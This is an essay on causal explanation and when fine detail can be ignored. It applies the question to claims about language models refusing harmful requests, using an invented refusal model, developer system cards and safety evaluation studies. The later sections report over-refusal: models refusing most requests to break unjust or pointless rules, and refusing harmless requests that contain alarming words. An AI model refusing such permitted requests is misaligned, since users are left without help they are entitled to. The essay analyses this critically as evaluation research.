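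We require that the details can make a difference, even though the aim is to show that we can ignore them, because this excludes details that were never relevant. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, gives the example of a football that someone kicks across a park while a spare ball lies at home. The path of the first ball obviously does not depend on where the spare one is. It is more interesting that we can predict the path from the motion of the ball's centre without knowing the positions of its molecules, even though the molecules make up the ball.

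Philosophers often defend high-level explanations by pointing out that many different fine states can realise the same coarse state, which they call multiple realisability. For example, many combinations of coins add up to one euro. Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition. It requires that all the fine states with the same coarse value also have the same effect on E.

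If we replace the café with a vending machine that accepts only one-euro and fifty-cent coins, ten ten-cent coins still add up to one euro but no longer buy a coffee. The question "what would happen if I put in one euro?" now has no single answer. Setting the total to one euro is an ambiguous intervention, meaning that we can do it in several ways with different effects.

Woodward's works differ on whether the total still counts as a cause in such a case. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he says that a coarse variable is a cause only if all, or almost all, the ways of realising its value have the same effect. His minimal condition (M*) is more lenient and requires only that some way of changing the total would change the outcome. *Explanatory autonomy* treats the strict and lenient conditions as two ways of tidying up causal language, each with advantages. On either view, someone who cites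 only the total leaves out something that affects whether the machine delivers a coffee.

Where conditional irrelevance holds, we can answer the same what-if questions about E with the coarse explanation as with the fine one. Knowing which coins the customer used tells us nothing more about when the café would have sold the coffee. This is why Woodward regards "uniformly impoverished" as an exaggeration. He agrees with Weslake that a complete physics would leave nothing out. But if we could derive the behaviour of a gas from that physics, we would also find that most of the details make no difference. The physical facts can determine an outcome even when a few coarse variables capture how the outcome depends on them.

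### Pressure in a gas

A litre of helium at room temperature and normal pressure contains about 2.5 × 10²² atoms. Each atom has a position and a momentum, and each of those takes three numbers to describe, so a complete description of the gas contains about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. We need only three numbers to explain the pressure: the number of atoms, the volume and the temperature.

Gas pressure comes from atoms bouncing off the walls of the container. If the atoms move equally in all directions, the pressure is P = Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where N is the number of atoms, m is the mass of each atom, V is the volume of the container, and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. If every atom moves at speed 5, that average is 25. If half the atoms move at speed 1 and the other half at speed 7, the average is (1 + 49)/2, which is also 25, so the pressure is the same.

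In a simple gas such as helium, temperature measures the average energy of the atoms' motion. Each atom's energy is ½mv², so the average doesn't depend on which atoms are fast and which are slow. Once we know the temperature, we can leave that detail out.

This wouldn't work with just any average. If half the atoms move at speed 1 and half at speed 9, their average speed is 5, the same as if they all moved at speed 5. But the average of the squared speeds is 41 instead of 25, so the pressure is 64% higher. The individual speeds are therefore relevant to the pressure conditional on the average speed, but irrelevant conditional on the temperature. Someone who tried only the average speed might conclude that no coarse description of the gas is good enough.

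Woodward says that it is "almost but not quite true" that the details are irrelevant here. For example, if all the atoms in a rectangular box moved exactly parallel to one of its edges, they would press on two of the walls and not on the other four, although their average energy could be the same as before. Such states form a set of measure zero, which means that the probability of picking one at random is zero, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board.

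Woodward takes the exceptions to be of this kind, but whether they are depends on how long we watch the gas. Atoms moving almost parallel to an edge would also press unevenly on the walls until collisions scattered them. Such states have an extremely small but nonzero probability.

Whether detail can be left out also depends on what we want to explain. Physicists need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat it takes to warm a gas by one degree, but they can ignore it when explaining many other aspects of the gas's behaviour.

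### Model chaos

Woodward borrows the term "model chaos" from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff. They discuss a simple computer model that leaves out most of what a fluid's molecules do but still produces realistic flow, whatever the precise details of the programming. They argue that physics would be impossible if every detail mattered, because even a model of a bulldozer would have to include its quarks. Physicists usually avoid this situation, which is model chaos, because what happens at very small scales tends to affect larger ones only through a few variables.

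Some systems are designed to be chaotic in this sense. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and its designers make sure that changing a single letter in the file scrambles the whole string. If we want to explain why the string for a certain novel begins with a 7, the novel's length, subject and style don't help. We have to go through the calculation using every letter.

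However, the individual letters become irrelevant if we use a coarse variable for whether the text is one whose string begins with a 7. This resembles Franklin-Hall's lumped variable that is "yes" in exactly the situations where a pigeon would peck. Woodward's description of model chaos allows for such variables, because he requires only that there be no suitable coarse variables "of a sort that we are able to formulate or measure". But this means that whether a system is chaotic depends partly on our abilities, and it could stop being chaotic in this sense when somebody thought of a better variable or built a better instrument.

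### Details that matter only sometimes

Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance may be uncommon, and he describes weaker forms. The details may be irrelevant for almost all of their values, as in the gas example. Or they may be irrelevant as long as the variables stay within a certain range, preferably one that includes the values we are most likely to encounter.

The best response to the argument about the car is that the omitted detail is irrelevant within a range. The condition of the fuel line is still relevant given the position of the pedal, since a blocked line would stop the car from speeding up. But among cars in working order, small differences between fuel lines hardly matter. A driver can therefore explain why the car sped up by citing only the pedal, while a mechanic, who mostly sees cars that don't work, needs to know about the parts. Franklin-Hall is right that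 describing the mechanism lets us answer further questions, but many of these are about broken cars.

Robertson develops Woodward's idea into what she calls generalised autonomy, which applies to laws and to changes over time as well as to causes. She states it in terms of probabilities. Let A and B be coarse facts, such as that the water in a kettle boils and that its temperature is 100°C, and let b be the exact motion of the water molecules. Taken by itself, b affects how likely the water is to boil. But A is autonomous from b, given B, if

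P(A | B and b) = P(A | B).

Once we know the temperature, learning how each molecule moves does not change the probability that the water boils. A weaker version of this condition requires only that the probability stay approximately the same.

One of Robertson's examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If we know where a glider is now, we can predict that it will be ten cells further along the diagonal after 40 steps, without knowing the rest of the grid. The prediction fails only if the glider runs into other live cells. We can restore strict irrelevance by adding the condition that nothing gets in the glider's way, but then we have to look at the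 individual cells to check it.

Details can be strictly irrelevant even when a coarse relation is unreliable. Suppose that 10% of smokers with certain risk factors develop cancer, and that it is truly random which ones do. We then cannot predict who will fall ill, but the probability remains 10% however much we know about an individual smoker.

Robertson mentions the coin toss as a classic case in which a coarse rule, that heads comes up half the time, holds even though each result depends on the coin's exact motion. But by her own formula, the exact motion is relevant to whether the coin lands heads, because anyone who knew it could predict the result. It may be almost irrelevant to a different question, such as whether roughly half of a thousand tosses come up heads.

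Robertson also uses probabilities where Woodward uses interventions, and this difference matters. If every kettle we had observed stood at sea level, our statistics would show no effect of air pressure on whether water boils at 100°C. We would discover the effect only by taking a kettle up a mountain. A detail can therefore seem irrelevant merely because it has not varied. Woodward's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what would happen if someone changed the detail.

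### Explanations that mix levels

If details still matter after we fix the coarse variables, Woodward thinks a good explanation should include them. He expects this to be common in psychology. Two students may be equally interested in a lecture and equally determined to stay awake, but if one of them has taken a sedative, we have to mention the drug to explain why only that student fell asleep. The best explanation will cite both psychological and biological variables, but it doesn't have to cite quarks. Woodward thinks people overlook such cases because they picture only two levels, with fundamental physics at the bottom and everything else on top.

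A more detailed explanation does not always answer the questions that a coarser one does. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how electrical currents across a neuron's membrane produce a pulse. Neuroscientists can use it to work out when a neuron will fire and what shape the pulse will have, but not how the molecules that let the current through open and close. Models of those molecules can explain that, but according to a review that Woodward discusses, nobody can calculate a neuron's firing from molecular variables alone. The original puzzle assumed that the finer model would answer both kinds of question.

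Robertson adds that autonomy applies to particular facts, not to entire sciences. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without quantum mechanics, but she cites evidence that explaining how they navigate requires it.

### How much of the preference is practical

Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation is no worse than a fine one when the omitted detail meets the conditions for irrelevance, and none of this shows that the coarse one is better.

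Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the idea that to explain an event is to identify interventions that would have prevented it. By this standard, one explanation is clearly better than another if it contains all of the other's information about such interventions, and more. This gives him a reason to prefer the colour red to one of its shades as the explanation of a pigeon's peck, without also preferring a variable that lumps red together with tickling.

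His reasoning applies to Franklin-Hall's rabbits, whose numbers fell because there were more foxes. If we cite the foxes, we imply that controlling them would have been enough to keep more rabbits alive. If we say instead that there were more foxes, or a flood, or an outbreak of disease, we imply only that the rabbits would have been fine if none of these things had happened. That leaves open the possibility that a flood was responsible and that controlling the foxes would have been useless. The lumped explanation covers more ways for rabbits to die out, but it omits the fact that controlling the foxes would have been enough.

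Blanchard's argument works well against explanations that are too abstract, but less well against those that are too detailed. Suppose someone gives the exact number of foxes and a rule for how many rabbits would have survived with any other number. This explanation contains everything we can learn from "there were more foxes". Blanchard thinks a coarse explanation describes the same dependence more elegantly and economically, and he is not convinced that Woodward was right to stop counting this in its favour. But economy seems to benefit the people who use an explanation, and Weslake and Franklin-Hall had set aside that sort of advantage as practical.

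Whether we can leave details out is a separate question from why we want to, and it depends largely on what the world is like. We will not find a simple explanation of why a novel's hash string begins with a 7, however much we might want one. Robertson similarly argues that if biologists ignored quantum physics only because it was too difficult for them, it would be remarkably lucky that biology works so well.

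Our reasons for wanting to leave details out are more practical. On Woodward's account, someone who had both the detailed and the coarse explanation in full, and could use either with equal ease, would have no reason to prefer the coarse one. Practical considerations also affect how many exceptions we tolerate. As Robertson notes, "smoking causes cancer" is detailed enough for health policy, but a doctor tailoring treatment to a patient may need to know about the patient's genes and how much they smoke.

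### Whether one cause excludes the other

List and Menzies draw a stronger conclusion from a condition much like Woodward's. They call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if it holds however the coarse cause is realised. The relation between paying one euro and getting a coffee is realisation-insensitive in the café but not at the vending machine. On their view, if a relation is realisation-insensitive, the coarse variable is the cause and the fine one is not. They would therefore reject the claim that the customer got the coffee because she handed over two fifty-cent coins. Woodward thinks the claim is true but explains less than the total does.

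Much of the interest in this disagreement comes from the philosophy of mind. Jaegwon Kim argued that if the state of someone's brain is enough to make her raise her arm, her decision to raise it is not also a cause, unless it is identical to the brain state. List and Menzies reverse the argument, saying that if she would have raised her arm however her brain had realised the decision, then the decision is the cause and the brain state is not. On Woodward's view, both can be causes.

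Kim claimed that his argument relied on a "perfectly intuitive" understanding of causation. In *Experiments on causal exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this claim in three experiments on people without philosophical training and found little support for it. Participants were willing to count both a multiply realisable property and its realisers as causes, and they saw no problem in an effect regularly having both as causes.

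This fits Woodward's view better than Kim's or List and Menzies's, at least as an account of how people ordinarily think about causes. It doesn't establish which of the two causes gives the better explanation, because someone can agree that a brain state caused an arm to go up and still think the decision explains it better. Even if everyone preferred the decision, this would show only which explanation people find more satisfying, perhaps only because it is easier to follow.

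## What it means to say that a model refuses a kind of request

Someone who says "the model refuses harmful requests" mentions one feature of the requests and leaves out their wording. This omission doesn't matter if, once we know whether a request is harmful, its wording makes no further difference to whether the model refuses it. If it does, whether the sentence is true can depend on what the speaker means and which requests they have in mind.

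### An invented model

Suppose that how likely a chat model is to refuse a request depends only on whether the request is harmful and whether it contains an alarming word such as "poison". The table gives the probability of refusal for each kind of request. All the numbers are invented.

| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Harmless | 0.30 | 0.01 |

A harmful request may contain the word "poison", as in "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?", or omit it, as in "Which leftovers would make my neighbour's dog seriously ill?" The same is true of harmless requests, such as "What should I do if my dog eats rat poison?" and "How often should I feed my dog?"

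We need probabilities because chat programs usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal once and an answer the next time. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) treats a language model as a set of probability distributions over replies, one for each prompt. On his view, we find out what the model might have done with another prompt by running it on that prompt. If our model has just refused the question about poisoning the dog, we can say only that it would have refused the one about leftovers with probability 0.60.

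Suppose Ana and Ben each test the model on 1,000 harmful requests. Of Ana's requests, 900 contain an alarming word, so she can expect 900 × 0.98 + 100 × 0.60 = 942 refusals. Only 200 of Ben's do, so he can expect 200 × 0.98 + 800 × 0.60 = 676. Ana reports that the model refuses over 90% of harmful requests, and Ben reports that it refuses about two thirds. Both are correct, although they tested the same model. If w is the share of harmful requests that contain the word, the refusal rate is 0.60 + 0.38w, which is above 90% only if w is more than about 0.79.

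Ana and Ben get different results because the wording is not conditionally irrelevant. Removing the word lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.98 to 0.60 for harmful requests and from 0.30 to 0.01 for harmless ones. An explanation that cites only harmfulness therefore leaves out something refusals depend on.

Whatever the mix, the model is still more likely to refuse any harmful request than any harmless one. The lowest probability of refusal for a harmful request is 0.60, and the highest for a harmless request is 0.30. But the size of the gap depends on the mix, from 30 percentage points if only the harmless requests contain the word to 97 points if only the harmful ones do.

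Even this comparison depends on the probabilities. If the model refused harmless requests containing the word with probability 0.70 instead of 0.30, a tester could find that it refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones, provided all her harmless requests contained the word and none of her harmful ones did. Harm would still make a refusal more likely both among requests with the word and among those without it, but she couldn't discover this from her test.

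With other numbers, the coarse claim is good enough. Suppose the model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.97 when they contain the word and 0.95 when they don't, and harmless requests with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. Ana would then expect the model to refuse 96.8% of her requests, and Ben 95.4% of his. Any other mix of harmful requests would give a rate between 95% and 97%, so "the model refuses over 90% of harmful requests" would be true of all of them. The wording would still make a small difference, but ignoring it would rarely lead to a mistake.

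### Setting cholesterol to medium

We can also make a request harmful and see what happens. This intervention is ambiguous because the harmful request may or may not contain an alarming word, which could affect whether the model refuses.

The standard example comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that low-density cholesterol causes heart disease while high-density cholesterol prevents it. In a simplified version, each kind is either high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 10% if high-density cholesterol is the high one and 80% if low-density cholesterol is. So the effect of setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium depends on which kind is high.

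Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers. We could give both risks, average them according to how likely we think each combination is, or say that we can't tell. The fourth answer, which they call misleading, is to give one risk without mentioning that the other is possible. They point out that a randomised trial would produce this kind of answer, because nothing in its results would show that they depended on how the doctors had changed the total.

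Merely observing people doesn't help either. On Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, 12% of the population have the safer medium combination and 32% have the more dangerous one, so about 61% of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, but nobody in this group has a 61% risk. Similarly, Ana's refusal rate of 94.2% is not the probability of refusal for any of her requests. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) reports that real studies of total cholesterol often have conflicting results, and takes this as a sign that the two kinds of cholesterol should not have been combined.

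But combining them can be harmless. In a second version of the example, the risk is 30% for both medium combinations. Setting the total to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still no definite effect on another disease that only high-density cholesterol causes. Dong concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular effect. He thinks researchers should ask whether to use a variable as a cause in a given study, rather than whether it is a cause in general.

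The ambiguity is milder in the invented model than in the first version of the cholesterol example. In the cholesterol example, setting the total to medium can raise or lower a patient's risk, since the average in that population is about 48%. In the invented model, making a harmless request harmful always makes a refusal more likely, whether or not we also add or remove an alarming word, and only the size of the effect is ambiguous.

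### Two ways to get a single number

In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) want to keep using coarse variables when interventions on them are ambiguous. In their example, an insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another. The effect of buying a cheap plan depends on which one the customer buys, so they suggest treating the purchase as a random choice between the two.

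We then have to know how likely each plan is. In the example, customers with cheap plans from one company have the better plan 80% of the time, so the company approves 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of their claims. At the other company the shares are reversed, so it approves 26%. The coarse question has an answer again, but only for a given company, just as "how often does the model refuse harmful requests?" has an answer only for a given mix of requests.

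Judea Pearl, who introduced the notation for setting variables, denies that such interventions are ambiguous. Other researchers had argued that obesity has no definite effect on mortality, because the effect depends on whether people change their weight through diet or exercise. Pearl replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that P(death | do(obese)) refers to the smallest hypothetical intervention that would make someone obese, and was never supposed to depend on the method.

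The smallest intervention on a request might be to change "How can I get into my car without the key?" to "How can I get into my neighbour's car without the key?" This makes the request harmful without adding or removing an alarming word. But the effect still depends on the original request. The probability of refusal rises from 0.01 to 0.60 if the request has no alarming word, and from 0.30 to 0.98 if it has one.

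To get a single value for P(refusal | do(harmful)), we have to average over all the requests we might have edited. If 20% of them contain the word, the value is 0.676. The refusal rate among the harmful requests people actually send, P(refusal | harmful), could be quite different. If 90% of those contain the word, it is 0.942. Pearl's proposal therefore settles how to edit a request, but we still have to say which requests to average over.

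### Whether harmfulness causes refusal

Harmfulness clearly causes refusals under Woodward's minimal condition (M*), which requires only that some intervention on harmfulness would change the outcome. The edit to the question about the car is such an intervention. Woodward notes that the condition also works for systems that involve chance if we ask whether the intervention changes the probability of the effect.

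The stricter condition, (M**), requires the cause to have two values such that every intervention changing it from one to the other changes the effect in the same way. By this standard, the target's scarlet colour did not cause the pigeon to peck, because changing the target to blue would have stopped the pecking but changing it to crimson would not.

Whether harmfulness passes this stricter test depends on how we describe the response and the background. If the effect is the exact probability of a refusal, harmfulness fails, because making a request harmful raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.98 in some cases and from 0.01 to 0.60 in others. If we consider only requests without an alarming word, harmfulness passes, because it always raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.60.

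Harmfulness also passes for all requests if we only ask whether the model is more likely than not to refuse. The answer is yes for both kinds of harmful request and no for both kinds of harmless one. But if we ask whether the model refuses at least nine times out of ten, harmfulness fails again, because making a request harmful raises the refusal rate to that level only if the request contains the word. The model's behaviour is the same whichever question we ask.

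Meeting (M**) doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Suppose we grade requests as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and the wording affects the model's response only to the mildly harmful ones. Harmfulness then meets (M**), because every change from harmless to severely harmful has the same effect. But someone who knew only this could not predict how the model responds to mildly harmful requests.

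### Four readings of the claim

Someone who says that a model refuses harmful requests may mean that it refuses all of them. The invented model does not, since it answers one in fifty even of those that contain an alarming word. If someone twice sends it a harmful request without the word, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.60² = 64%. Requiring a refusal every time is too strict for most purposes, but it may be what matters if a single answer could do great damage. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, similarly note that we may worry if there is any situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech.

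The speaker may instead mean that the model refuses a large share of harmful requests in some population, such as a test set or the requests a company's customers sent last month. "It refuses over 90%" is true of Ana's requests and false of Ben's. If the speaker doesn't name the population, we can't check the claim.

The claim that a model refuses harmful requests can also mean that it refuses them more often than harmless ones. People often want to know this when they ask whether a model can tell the two apart. The claim can be true even if the model makes frequent mistakes, as the invented model does when it answers 40% of harmful requests that avoid the word and refuses 30% of harmless ones that contain it.

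Finally, the claim may describe a disposition, meaning how the model would respond under normal conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model that one family uses only for recipes could still be disposed to refuse harmful requests. A disposition also allows for exceptions under abnormal conditions, just as a glass that survives a fall onto a mattress is still fragile.

Harding and Sharadin's account of capabilities helps make this reading more precise. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He still has this ability when he makes mistakes in poor light. But he might sort a set of vases perfectly and still lack the ability, if he was only separating worn vases from well-kept ones and all the forgeries happened to be worn.

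They propose that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. In their behavioural test, the output should change when we change something relevant to the task and stay the same when we change something irrelevant. If we ask a model for 23 + 34, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we replace "+" with "plus".

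To apply the test to refusals, we would count harmfulness as relevant and the alarming word as irrelevant. A filter that refused exactly the requests containing the word would refuse 90% of Ana's harmful requests, almost as many as the invented model. But it would fail both parts of the test, because it would stop refusing a harmful request if we rephrased it without the word, and would still refuse a request if we made it harmless but kept the word. The invented model does better because it responds to harm when the wording stays the same, but the word affects it too.

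Harding and Sharadin's account, however, covers what a model can do, and "the model refuses harmful requests" is about what it does. A model that refused harmful requests only after a user told it to would have the capability, because it only has to refuse them under some background conditions, but we wouldn't normally say that it refuses such requests. To say whether a model is disposed to refuse them, we have to decide which conditions are normal.

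A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training to refuse, might count as abnormal. It is harder to call a request abnormal because it avoids the word "poison". People avoid the word all the time without thinking about it, and someone who wants help poisoning a dog has an obvious reason to. If such requests are normal, a refusal rate of 60% is surely too low for the invented model to count as disposed to refuse harmful requests. We also can't define normal conditions as those in which the model refuses, since every model would then have the disposition.

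The term "the model" can also be ambiguous. A company may give its model hidden instructions or run a separate program that blocks certain requests. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the function that the network computes and treat everything else as background conditions, but they regard this choice as largely a matter of convention. If a separate program blocks most requests that contain "poison", a customer could say that "the model" refuses them, a researcher with access to the bare network could say that it doesn't, and both could be right.

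Some definitions combine these readings. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability, on a given distribution of queries and prompts, if its average performance is well above a baseline and withstands small changes in wording. If the baseline were 80%, for example, the invented model would meet the first requirement on Ana's requests but would hardly meet the second, since avoiding one word lowers the refusal rate by 38 points. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for stable patterns within groups of similar test items and does not treat a single failure as proof that a capability is missing. For the invented model, this approach would give four refusal rates instead of one, and Ana and Ben would agree about all of them.

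### Depending on a description and being false

The table applies the four readings to Ana's and Ben's requests.

| Reading | Ana's requests | Ben's requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses every harmful request | False | False |
| It refuses over 90% of the harmful requests in the set | True | False |
| It is more likely to refuse any harmful request than any harmless one | True | True |
| It is disposed to refuse harmful requests under normal conditions | Depends on what is normal | Depends on what is normal |

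Only the verdict on the claim about a rate changes between the two columns, but the verdicts can also depend on what we count as a refusal and how we group requests. Suppose that in two thirds of its refusals of harmful requests without an alarming word, the model apologises and then helps anyway. If we stop counting these replies as refusals, the probability of refusal for such requests falls from 0.60 to 0.20. This is below the 0.30 for harmless requests that contain the word, so the comparison is no longer true. The comparison would also be false if we grouped requests by language and found that the model refuses only 20% of harmful requests in Welsh.

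The every-case claim is less sensitive to such choices. It stays false whatever the mix of requests, and also if we count fewer replies as refusals. It could become true only if we changed what counts as harmful or as a refusal enough to remove every exception.

A claim that depends on a description in this way can still be true. Whether "The shop is ten minutes away" is true may depend on whether a person is driving or walking, but once we know which, it is a matter of fact. Likewise, once we know which requests Ana used and which replies she counted as refusals, it is true that the model refused over 90% of those requests. If she leaves out the wording of her requests, her report is incomplete in the way that Woodward calls omission. Ben's results show that her report would be false if she added that the model would refuse over 90% of any other set of harmful requests.

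## Tests that vary the request and record the response

AI developers regularly publish claims like Ana's about their own models. A company that releases a model usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. The figures in a system card depend on the same choices on which Ana and Ben differed, and on which replies the testers counted.

### What developers report

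OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 1 for three categories of request about biology. Severe requests carry the greatest risk of misuse, dual-use requests could help with either legitimate research or building a weapon, and benign requests are harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

| Requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
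| Severe | Safe replies | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe replies | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No unnecessary refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The prompts came from real conversations, from testers trying to provoke unsafe answers, and from synthetic examples that the company had kept out of training. The company tested the model without the separate monitoring programs that its products use.

In its safety tests, OpenAI generally counts a reply as safe if it contains nothing that the company's policies disallow. A reply that gives some general information but withholds the dangerous details can therefore count as safe, so a score of 0.998 does not mean that Astra refused 99.8% of the severe requests.

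OpenAI also reports that, overall, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. In biology, however, refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, if we read the scores as shares. The overall claim can still be true because it covers many topics, but a biologist who relied on it would wrongly expect fewer unnecessary refusals.

The choice of requests can even change which model looks safer in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on a set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on cybersecurity prompts from real chats, GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, has a slightly higher safety score, 0.983 against 0.970.

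The jailbreak figures may also exaggerate the difference between the models. The system card describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, some of them about cybersecurity, that other models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly on it. If the 91.5% comes from prompts of this kind, the comparison puts the earlier model at a disadvantage.

Another of the company's tests comes close to testing the strictest reading of "the model refuses harmful requests", which is that it refuses every time. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts its approach based on the answers. The model fails if it gives unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts, so passing is much harder than doing well on average.

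A model's response can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. Two people could send the same words and get different replies, so a claim about what the model refuses has to include which setting the model was in.

Finally, a score can change because the grading changed. *Section 8*, an online summary of a report by Anthropic, Claude's developer, covers long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview responded appropriately 94% of the time, against 64% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and attributes the improvement to updated graders. If that is right, we can't tell from these two numbers how much the model's behaviour improved.

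### Requests to break unjust rules

Developers mostly sort requests by topic and by how harmful they are. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, sort them by whether the user wants to break a rule that deserves to be obeyed. They use five kinds of case:

- The rule is just, and the user has no good reason to break it. These cases serve as the control.
- Whoever imposed the rule had no right to, as when a military junta declares a curfew.
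- The rule itself is unjust or pointless, such as an employer's ban on wearing red.
- The rule is reasonable but somebody applies it unfairly. For example, health inspectors visit one market stall every week and never visit its neighbours.
- The rule is fine, but the circumstances justify an exception. A hiker might have to cross private farmland because a flood has washed out the only trail.

They crossed these five kinds with 19 types of authority, including national governments, families, landlords and sports clubs, and left out combinations that made little sense. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview then wrote 1,290 requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each user asks for help with breaking the rule, not with writing a complaint or finding a lawyer. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule, and cases where the user's method, such as forgery,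 would give a model a separate reason to refuse.

Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. Some configurations differed only in whether the model's step-by-step reasoning was on. GPT-5.4 then sorted the replies into those with advice the user could follow, outright refusals, and deflections, which offer sympathy or alternatives but leave the user unable to do what they asked. Two people checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with nearly all of them.

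The models refused 14,650 of 19,430 requests (75.4%) to break rules that did not deserve compliance, if deflections are counted as refusals. They refused 95.8% of the control requests. Whether the rule deserved compliance therefore seems to have made some difference to how often they refused, but less than one might hope.

The models may have refused because many of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. An automated check flagged 57.4% of the cases with bad rules for this reason, but the models still refused 59.6% of the rest. We can estimate refusal rates for all four combinations from these and the other figures that Pattison and colleagues report.

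| | Calls for dangerous knowledge | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Rule deserves compliance | 96% | 93% |
| Rule does not deserve compliance | 87% | 60% |

Neither "the user asked for help breaking a rule" nor "the user asked for something harmful" fully explains these refusals. The four rates would be equal if only rule-breaking mattered, and they aren't. The models also refused more than half of the requests in the bottom right cell, where the rule is bad and the knowledge is safe, though they should have helped with most of these if only harm mattered. An explanation that includes both the danger of the knowledge and the standing of the rule is better by Woodward's (P*) than one that includes either alone, because it shows more of what the refusals depend on.

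But the study doesn't show that rule-breaking itself leads to refusals, because every request involved breaking a rule. Testing this would require pairs of requests that differ only in whether there is a rule. For instance, one person might want to hide a small satellite dish from a housing association that bans them, and another might want to hide it because it is ugly. If models helped only the second person, the rule would explain the difference. If they helped both or neither, the refusals in the study would need another explanation.

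The requests with good and bad rules aren't matched pairs either. Their stories differ, so they may differ in more than whether the rule is good or bad. The table separates out one such difference, whether the request requires dangerous knowledge, but there could be others. Some requests in the bottom right cell may still involve a harm, such as the user risking a fine. The judge found that about 70% of the replies that didn't help appealed to some harm independent of the rule, although the human reviewers thought the judge was too quick to find such appeals.

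The 75.4% is also an average over very different models. Grok-4 refused 42% of the requests with bad rules, and one version of GPT-5.4 refused 92%. Five of the 18 configurations were versions of GPT-5.4, and all five refused at least 89%. Without them, the average would be about 70%. Grok-4 also helped with a third of the control requests, so it was mostly more willing to help in general, rather than much better at telling good rules from bad ones.

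### Discussing the reason and refusing anyway

The judge also recorded whether each reply considered that the rule might not deserve compliance. Replies did so in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules and 4.5% of the control cases. Of the replies that refused requests with bad rules, 56.5% did so. Pattison and colleagues conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' capacity to reason about whether rules are legitimate.

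The paper's numbers support this more strongly than it points out. We can calculate from them that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they discussed the standing of the rule and about 23% of the cases where they didn't, so we can predict almost nothing about whether a reply helps from whether it discusses the user's reason.

Such discussion doesn't by itself show that the models recognised the rule was bad and refused anyway, because a reply counts as discussing the question even if it concludes that the user should obey. The human reviewers also found that the judge marked replies as containing such discussion too often, although it was nearly always right when it marked them as containing none. The true share of refusals that discuss the reason is probably lower than 56.5%.

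What a reply discusses is also distinct from what led to it. A model could write a paragraph about an unjust landlord because such paragraphs often follow requests like this one, while something else in the request determines whether it helps. It could also help without discussing the rule, as the models did in roughly 40% of the cases where they helped. To find out whether recognising an unjust rule affects refusal, researchers would have to change whether the model recognises the rule as unjust and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

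### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They correspond to the cell for harmless requests with an alarming word in the invented model's table. Pattison and colleagues describe XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests that share words with unsafe ones. One asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. This request is harmless, so harm in it can't be the reason a model refuses to answer.

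Refusals of safe requests alone don't show that a model ignores harm, since it may still refuse harmful requests more often. Researchers used OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 requests, to compare how 32 models handled safe and harmful requests. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more safe ones too. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

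One explanation is that the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well but differ in how cautious they are. Suppose each model scores every request for how suspicious it looks and refuses those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold would then increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Models that responded only to alarming words would produce the same correlation if those words were common in both sets. To tell the two explanations apart, we need harmful requests without alarming words and harmless requests with them.

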